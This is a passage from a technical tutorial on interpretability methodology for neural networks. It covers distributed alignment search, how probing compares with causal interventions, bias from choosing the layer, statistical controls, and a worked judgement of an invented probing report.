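Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction automatically. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, which predicts the correct output after any swap. DAS then trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping the first few rotated coordinates makes the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, and both the network and the algorithm stay frozen. A probe trained only to predict labels can find a direction the network doesn't use, as the least-squares probes of Emneby and colleagues did.

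The researcher chooses the number of coordinates in advance, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number. The final score should come from swaps that DAS was not trained on, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025).

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs agree, meaning that the objects match in both or in neither. Under the hypothesis that the network computes the two comparisons separately, DAS reached 100% accuracy on the swaps used for fitting, while the best result from groups of whole neurons was 73%. Under the hypothesis that the network only stores the first object, DAS reached about 52%, close to chance.

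A perfect score doesn't prove that the network represents the concept. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second rotation split off a part of that subspace that carried the identity of one of the words, with 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and later layers worked out the relation. The same check on the object-matching network gave 51%, so that network does seem to represent the comparison itself.

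### Decodable without effect, effective without being decodable

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes and interventions in a vision transformer that counts one to ten black shapes on a grid. The network keeps one activation vector for each square patch of the image and another, called the CLS token, which it uses to produce its answer. It was 100% accurate on test images.

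They copied whole vectors between images with different counts and trained linear probes to predict the count from a single vector:

| Vector | Layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape | Middle | Low but rising | Changes the count |
| Patch with a shape | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token | Final | Above 90% | Changes the count |

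In the first row's experiment, the researchers chose a shape that appears in both a one-shape image and a two-shape image. They copied the vector for that shape's patch from the two-shape image to the one-shape image. Surprisingly, the network then output "two", although the image still contained one shape.

The two rows without an effect have plausible explanations. The answer comes from the CLS token, so once the count has reached that token, the patches can no longer influence the answer. In the middle layers, the CLS token still receives information from the patches, and that information can overwrite whatever the researchers copy into the token.

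The evidence that a poorly decodable vector can have an effect is weaker. Each probe was trained on only about 750 images, using vectors of 768 entries, so a better probe might have found more. Copying also transfers everything in the vector, not just the count. In images with three or four shapes, copying a middle-layer patch moved the answer towards the source's count, but often not all the way. The patch may carry a rough signal that other shapes are present, which a probe for the exact count would miss.

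*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B. Two kinds of question were worded so differently that a probe on the full activations could always tell them apart, and a single random direction was 82.5% accurate on average. One direction had a very strong effect on the output but was only 54.0% accurate.

### Two attempts to connect probes to the computation

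*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces which of the network's earlier calculations produce a probe's score. Its method, concept-targeted attribution, replaces parts of the network with an approximation made of sparse features, then traces how each feature contributes to the probe's score. Earlier work traced contributions to the next token's score instead, and the paper compares the features in the two traces.

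In Gemma-2-2B, removing features found only in the toxicity probe's trace cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token for any prompt. Removing features found only in the next token's trace changed that token for every prompt but left the probe's score at 101.8. Removing the features common to both traces lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the next token for 38% of prompts, so the calculations of the probe's score and the next token overlap.

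The separation is partly built in, because the method selects probe-only features that don't appear in the token's trace. An unchanged next token also doesn't rule out an effect later in the reply. The results for truthfulness were weaker. Removing the probe-only features changed 25% of tokens in Gemma and hardly affected the probe's score in Llama-3.2-1B.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure how sensitive the network's loss is to the directions a probe uses. They take the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations and calculate the share π of its squared length that lies in the probe's subspace. A random subspace with k of the d dimensions would contain a share of k/d on average. Concept energy compares the real probe with one trained on Hewitt and Liang's random labels:

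concept energy = log₂(π_real / (k/d)) − log₂(π_control / (k/d))

If the subspace has 10 of 1,000 dimensions, the expected share is 1%. If the real probe's share is 4% and the control's is 2%, concept energy is 2 − 1 = 1, which means the real probe's share is twice the control's.

A study of 12 concepts across 19 stages of training in two Pythia models found that concept energy first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This suggests that training acts on a concept's directions before probes improve most. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and the loss may not change in the way the concept predicts. Positive concept energy is therefore a reason to run an intervention but can't replace one.

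### Limits of causal tests

**Unnatural activations.** *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that an interchange can produce the predicted output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose one entry of the activations is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers ignore it. Another entry strongly affects the output but is 0 for every real input. Copying the component along (1, 1)/√2 from a source (1, 0) to a base (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second entry is now nonzero, so the output may change exactly as if the network used the concept.

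In this example, swapping each entry separately exposes the illusion, because neither swap changes the output. It also helps to check whether real inputs produce activations similar to the altered ones.

**Backup pathways.** An intervention may have no effect because another part of the network compensates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls behaviour overdetermined when several pathways are each sufficient to produce it. If a network stores a concept in two places and needs only one, erasing either copy alone changes nothing, and a researcher testing them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Erasing the concept at every layer, as in the part-of-speech experiment, reduces this risk but does more damage to the network's other computations.

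**Expressive alignment maps.** DAS uses rotations, but the same search can use more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs give different activations and that every possible output has some activations that produce it. The map can then identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to ones that produce that answer.

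Experiments confirmed this on language models with random weights. These models cannot name who receives something in a sentence, yet flexible maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on that task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map a network needs may be more informative than the accuracy.

The general proof doesn't apply when the search is restricted to rotations, but the search can still produce some false positives. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks, it failed on small ones, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high interchange accuracy, like a low probe loss, therefore needs to be compared with the result on a network with random weights.

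### What monitors and claims about reasoning require

A monitor only needs a concept to be decodable, but which concept it should decode depends on what its alarm is meant to signal. Palit and colleagues describe a prompt that quotes a toxic message in a harassment report. The model may detect the toxicity and still continue harmlessly with "removed". An alarm here is correct if the monitor is meant to find abusive text, but false if it is meant to warn that the model is about to write something abusive. Developers of the second kind of monitor have to test it against what the model goes on to write, not against labels for the prompt.

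A probe reading alone can't support a causal explanation such as "The model refused because it recognised the request as harmful", since a harmfulness probe would give the same reading if the refusal had come from a list of forbidden words. Supporting the explanation requires an interchange that makes the model refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one. Random directions must have weaker effects, and the same procedure must not have comparable success on a randomised network.

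Showing that a model ignores something, such as an applicant's gender, is even harder. If erasing gender from the model's representations doesn't change the output, the model may still use gender, because the erasure could have failed, the encoding could be nonlinear, or a backup pathway could carry the information. When the concept is easy to change in the text, researchers can test this more directly by altering only the words that reveal it and comparing the answers. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* used this test on artificial text, where the researchers could add or remove the concept exactly. This is often difficult in real text, since a name, a hobby or a former school may also reveal an applicant's gender.

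## Standards for a probing study, with a worked judgement

A reader can carry out the checks described so far only if the study gives enough detail. A probing study should report the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact claim: the concept is decodable, training made it so, no confound explains the result, or the network uses it | Each claim needs different evidence |
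| The class of probe and how the researchers tuned it | A loss applies to one class of probe, and uneven tuning can create a difference between two probes |
| The null loss, and the same probe's loss on controls | Without them, nobody can tell whether a loss is low or what produced it |
| The training size, the test size and the number of independent sources | Thousands of sentences from a few templates may be worth only a hundred independent ones |
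| An interval for every comparison that treats each source as one unit, and the variation between refitted probes | A difference may come from the choice of test examples or from one lucky training run |
| How the researchers chose the layer, and the loss at every layer | The best of many layers looks better than it is |
| The loss on new sources, and on examples where the concept and a likely confound differ | The probe may have learned something that only accompanies the concept |
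| Any intervention, with its own controls | No loss on stored activations can show that the network uses the concept |

### What methodologists ask for and what researchers do

Barez and colleagues ask for six things: control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, a causal test, results for all layers and not just the best, a clear distinction between decodability and use, and repeats with other random seeds and data splits. They do not ask for the null loss, the number of independent sources or a test on new kinds of data, so a study could meet all six standards with a probe that works only on templates it was trained on.

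Practice often falls short of even this. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 conference papers on explaining AI models. Only 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 23.5% had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. These figures cover explanation methods in general, so they are only a rough guide to probing.

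More direct evidence comes from networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found that earlier reports on such networks seldom included a randomised copy, a simple summary of the input, or a layer chosen without looking at the test scores. They tested six networks with all three controls. For three of the six, a randomised copy did at least as well as the trained network at recognising sleep stages, and the same was true for emotions. On emotions, a probe given only the signal strength in five frequency bands beat all six networks. They also found that two random draws of the same architecture differed in score by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so one randomised copy is not enough.

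Before the experiments described earlier, Sion ran a strict, preregistered test of whether a model represents the route it rejects. Sion fixed the layers to try, the selection rule, four baselines to beat and a minimum sample size in advance, then opened the test set once. The probe was right on both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, about what guessing would give. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. An earlier audit had found a worse problem. In all 300 pilot examples, the state the probe was meant to find was the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Sion replaced that target before collecting any activations.

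### Choosing the layer

If researchers probe every layer and report the lowest test loss, that loss will tend to be too low, because they are more likely to pick a layer whose loss was underestimated by chance. If 12 layers are equally good and each measured loss has an independent standard error of 0.02 nats, the lowest will be about 0.033 nats too low on average. The real bias tends to be smaller, because errors are usually similar in neighbouring layers.

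Some studies still choose the layer this way. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) openly reports the highest score across layers and uses no separate data to choose the layer. *PRISM* (2026) chose its layer on validation data and warns that the intervals for individual layers do not account for picking the best one. Another weakness of those intervals is that the 2,560 validation responses came from only 11 families of scenarios. When the researchers resampled whole families, over a third of the resamples contained no examples of one of the two classes.

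Jeon and colleagues estimated the bias from choosing a layer by its test score. In 36 combinations of dataset, network and trained or random weights, they compared the test scores of the layer that did best on the test set and the layer that did best on the validation set. The layer chosen by test score scored 0.034 higher on average and 0.191 higher in one case. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer seemed better than the final one when chosen by test score, but worse when chosen by validation score. These figures somewhat overstate the bias, because the difference can never be negative and includes cases where a small validation set led to the choice of a poor layer.

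In language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured an accuracy difference of 0.001 to 0.019, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a bias of at most 0.010. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports a negligible bias, but its check varied the number of components in the probe rather than the layer. The bias is small in some studies, but a reader cannot assume it is small in a study that did not measure it.

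The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on a validation set or on the training data, the latter as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). When data are scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts and test on each part in turn. Each time, they choose the layer and the penalty by a second round of splitting within the other four parts, so no example helps to choose the probe it tests.

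Nested cross-validation also shows whether the choice of layer is stable. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a study with 444 programming tasks, it selected layer 30 most often, but in only 16 of 50 splits, and selected layer 29 in 13. This supports a claim about a range of layers rather than about layer 30 alone.

Choosing settings after seeing the results is not always a serious flaw. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that the researchers chose the settings for its main analysis after seeing the results for all the options. But the probe was 83.1% accurate and a shuffled-label probe was 12.0% accurate, a gap far too large for the choice of settings to explain.

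### Tuning both probes by the loss

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* how a tuning decision can create a false result. They asked whether a record of an image classifier's internal routing improves predictions of its mistakes that already use its confidence in its answer. To test the method, they generated artificial labels that depended only on confidence, so routing could not help. A probe with one hidden layer still seemed to predict better with routing in 308 of 600 comparisons.

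The study compared losses, but the training software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy. Liang and colleagues repeated some comparisons on identical training runs, changing only which version they kept. Choosing by accuracy gave a false gain in 50 of 120 comparisons, and choosing by loss gave none. The false gains arose because choosing by accuracy kept a version of the confidence-only probe from much too early in training. Its loss was about 0.026 nats too high, which made routing look beneficial.

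Even when the choice was based on the loss, however, the comparison missed a real signal of about 0.005 nats in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A study that reports no difference should therefore also report the smallest difference it could have detected.

### The Dead Salmons procedure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways an explanation of a network can fail into four kinds:

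- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or comes from many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as linear probes for black and white discs did in Othello-GPT.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, researchers measure whether a concept is linearly decodable and report that the network computes it.

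The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because better statistics cannot remove it. Its example is a tiny system in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Three explanations predict the output perfectly: the system works through A, through B, or through both. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether it is A or B, because the two are interchangeable, but interventions can distinguish the three explanations. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which rules out B alone, and setting B to 1 likewise rules out A alone.

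The paper recommends that researchers proceed as follows:

1. State which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they measure error. For a probe, these include the dataset, the labels, the class of probe and the loss.
2. Report the error that remains with the best explanation.
3. Ask whether the evidence singles out one explanation, and if not, report all that fit.
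4. Give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices.
5. Compare the result with systems that lack the claimed structure, such as networks with some or all weights randomised, or partly trained ones.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

Most of this takes little compute. Researchers can resample stored activations, and several of the comparisons need at most one extra run of the network. But the comparison has to suit the claim. For example, the paper suggests rotating the activations at random. This would be a good test of a claim about individual neurons, but it would hardly change a linear probe's loss, because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

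The paper answers five objections, including these three. One is that better methods will solve these problems. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. Another is that a network runs one true algorithm. The paper does not deny this, but replies that the evidence must then single out that algorithm. A third is that researchers should choose the simplest explanation. The paper replies that several explanations may be equally simple, as with A and B.

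A fourth view is that explanations should only describe a network's behaviour statistically. That is enough for some questions, but a claim that a component performs a certain step is about what would happen if someone changed that component. Finally, some engineers care only whether an explanation is useful. The reply is that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it lacks controls or uncertainty estimates, which is convincing for monitors because a probe that seems to detect wrong answers may do no better than counting the words in each answer.

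The third step is the hardest to carry out because, for large networks, nobody knows in general which interventions would separate the competing explanations. The paper leaves this to future research. It also exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, and Barez and colleagues think researchers should use probes for that purpose. Researchers can claim the exemption for a probing study only if they present its result as a hypothesis.

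### Two protocols from 2026

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 prompts that asked for something mildly at odds with common values, such as an unkind message. The model responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The study probed the activations just before each reply to predict whether the model would ask a question or answer. Each activation vector had 8,192 entries, so a linear probe could fit any labels for 100 prompts perfectly.

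To guard against this, Jalal-Kamali used nested cross-validation, which keeps the test examples out of the choice of penalty, and also shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer, repeating the whole procedure each time, including the choice of penalty. Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onwards the real probe scored higher than all 200 shuffled runs. As a check on the prompts, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model, which had not written the replies, and it reached 0.72. A large part of the score may therefore reflect how ambiguous each prompt is.

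The peak is the best of 20 layers, but the shuffles test each layer separately. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers requires a p-value of 0.0025, and 200 shuffles cannot give one below 0.005. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because every probed layer from 36 to 76 scored at least 0.83. With 100 prompts, an accuracy of 0.866 is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the 14-point lead over the small model is imprecise. The study also did not test the probe on prompts from another source.

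Jalal-Kamali tested whether the network uses the information by intervening on one direction in the activations, the difference between the class averages. Adding this direction at layer 40 raised the share of clarifying questions on held-out prompts from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. Removing it from every layer cut the number of questions from 21 to 9 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. However, the experiment does not show that the network uses the direction the probe reads, because the direction tested was not the probe's weight vector.

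In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) had far more data and were concerned instead that probes for correct answers often fail on new datasets. They trained probes on three small language models' answers to questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. For each model and kind of probe, they chose the layer with the best TriviaQA validation score and kept that layer for two other datasets, HaluEval and PopQA, so they could not pick whichever layer scored best on each one. They also put each question in only one split and counted a result as significant only if none of 1,000 shuffles scored as high.

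The study tried to rule out shortcuts such as answer length by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and having the probe predict whether that word was right. In balanced data, neither the answer alone nor the added word alone can predict this label. Nonlinear probes reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA.

The balancing does not remove shortcuts for a nonlinear probe, though. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 30% of long ones. A probe that classifies "True" as right after short answers and "False" as right after long ones will be accurate 70% of the time, using only the answer's length and the added word. A probe with hidden layers can combine two features in this way, as the colour probes on Othello-GPT did. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the possibility. A probe given only the length and the added word would show how much of the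 score this shortcut could explain.

The study also considered only layers with a significant result on the TriviaQA test set, which could slightly inflate the TriviaQA scores but not those on the other two datasets. Most of the nonlinear probes used a single random seed, and the study included neither randomised networks nor an intervention. Its results therefore support the claim that something related to correctness can be decoded across datasets, but not that training put it there or that the models use it.

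### Judging the invented report

The invented report described a linear probe with a test loss of 0.20 nats, 38% lower than the null loss of 0.325 nats. Suppose its authors used validation data to choose the layer and now supply the missing comparisons.

They first train the same kind of probe on a randomised copy of the network, and it reaches a loss of 0.26 nats. This is 0.065 nats, or 20%, below the null loss. Training the network lowers the probe's loss by another 0.06 nats, or 18% of the null loss, so about half of the probe's improvement over the null loss did not require a trained network.

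The 0.06 difference between the two probes' average losses is an estimate from 500 test examples. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 across examples, so the standard error is 0.45/√500 ≈ 0.020 and the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10. The interval excludes zero, so training seems so far to have helped.

But the 500 examples come from 50 templates with ten sentences each, and differences within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, which widens the interval to between −0.02 and 0.14. Training may have added nothing, or more than twice the estimate. Even an unlimited number of sentences from the same templates would leave zero just inside the interval. The study would need about 163 templates of ten sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06. It should also use several randomised networks, since the interval does not include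 the variation between them.

The improvement over the null loss is larger, at 0.125 nats. If its standard deviation across examples is 0.5 and the correlation within templates is again 0.3, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21. The probe does better than the class frequencies even after the correction for templates.

All of these templates also appeared in the training data. On unseen templates the loss is 0.30, only about 8% below the null loss, and four fifths of the probe's improvement has disappeared. The probe may have learned how common the concept is in each familiar template. Calculating the loss of a baseline that predicts from the template alone would help check this. Even the 8% is uncertain, because the interval for this improvement of 0.025 nats would run from −0.06 to 0.11 on a new test set of the same size and structure.

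The report shows at most that a linear probe can predict the labels from this layer better than from the class frequencies alone, on new sentences from the templates the probe was trained on. It does not show that training the network made the concept easier to read, that the probe detects the concept rather than the template, or that the network uses the concept. It doesn't show that these claims are false either, and a test with more templates could still support the first two.

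### What each pattern permits

In the table below, a loss is low if it is clearly below the null loss on test data. None of the patterns is enough to show that the network uses the concept.

| Loss | Residual | Weights | Sample | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, including on new sources, and clearly below every control | About as large as label noise, with no pattern | Similar direction when refitted on separate data | Many independent sources | The concept is decodable, and training made it easier to read |
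| Low, but no lower than on randomised networks | Any | Any | Large enough for a narrow interval | The concept is decodable, but there is no sign that training made it easier to read |
| Low on familiar sources, near the null loss on new ones | Concentrated in the new sources | Any | Many examples from few sources | The probe can predict the labels only in the familiar sources |
| Low | Concentrated where the concept and a confound differ | Any | Enough examples where they differ | The probe mainly follows the confound |
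| Near zero in training, above the null loss in testing | Almost all on new examples | Change with every refit | Few training examples for each weight | None about the network, because the probe has overfitted |
| Low | Small | Largest weight share on directions where activations hardly vary | Ample | The concept is decodable, but the probe's direction may have no effect on the output |
| High for a linear probe, low for a flexible one | Large only for the linear probe | The linear probe's weights are not informative | Ample for both probes | The information is present, but not in linear form for these labels |
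| Near the null loss | Nearly the whole null loss | Not informative | Small, or the probe fails a positive control | None |
| Near the null loss for several kinds of probe | Nearly the whole null loss | Not informative | Large, and the probes pass a positive control of similar difficulty | These probes can read little or nothing about the concept from this layer |
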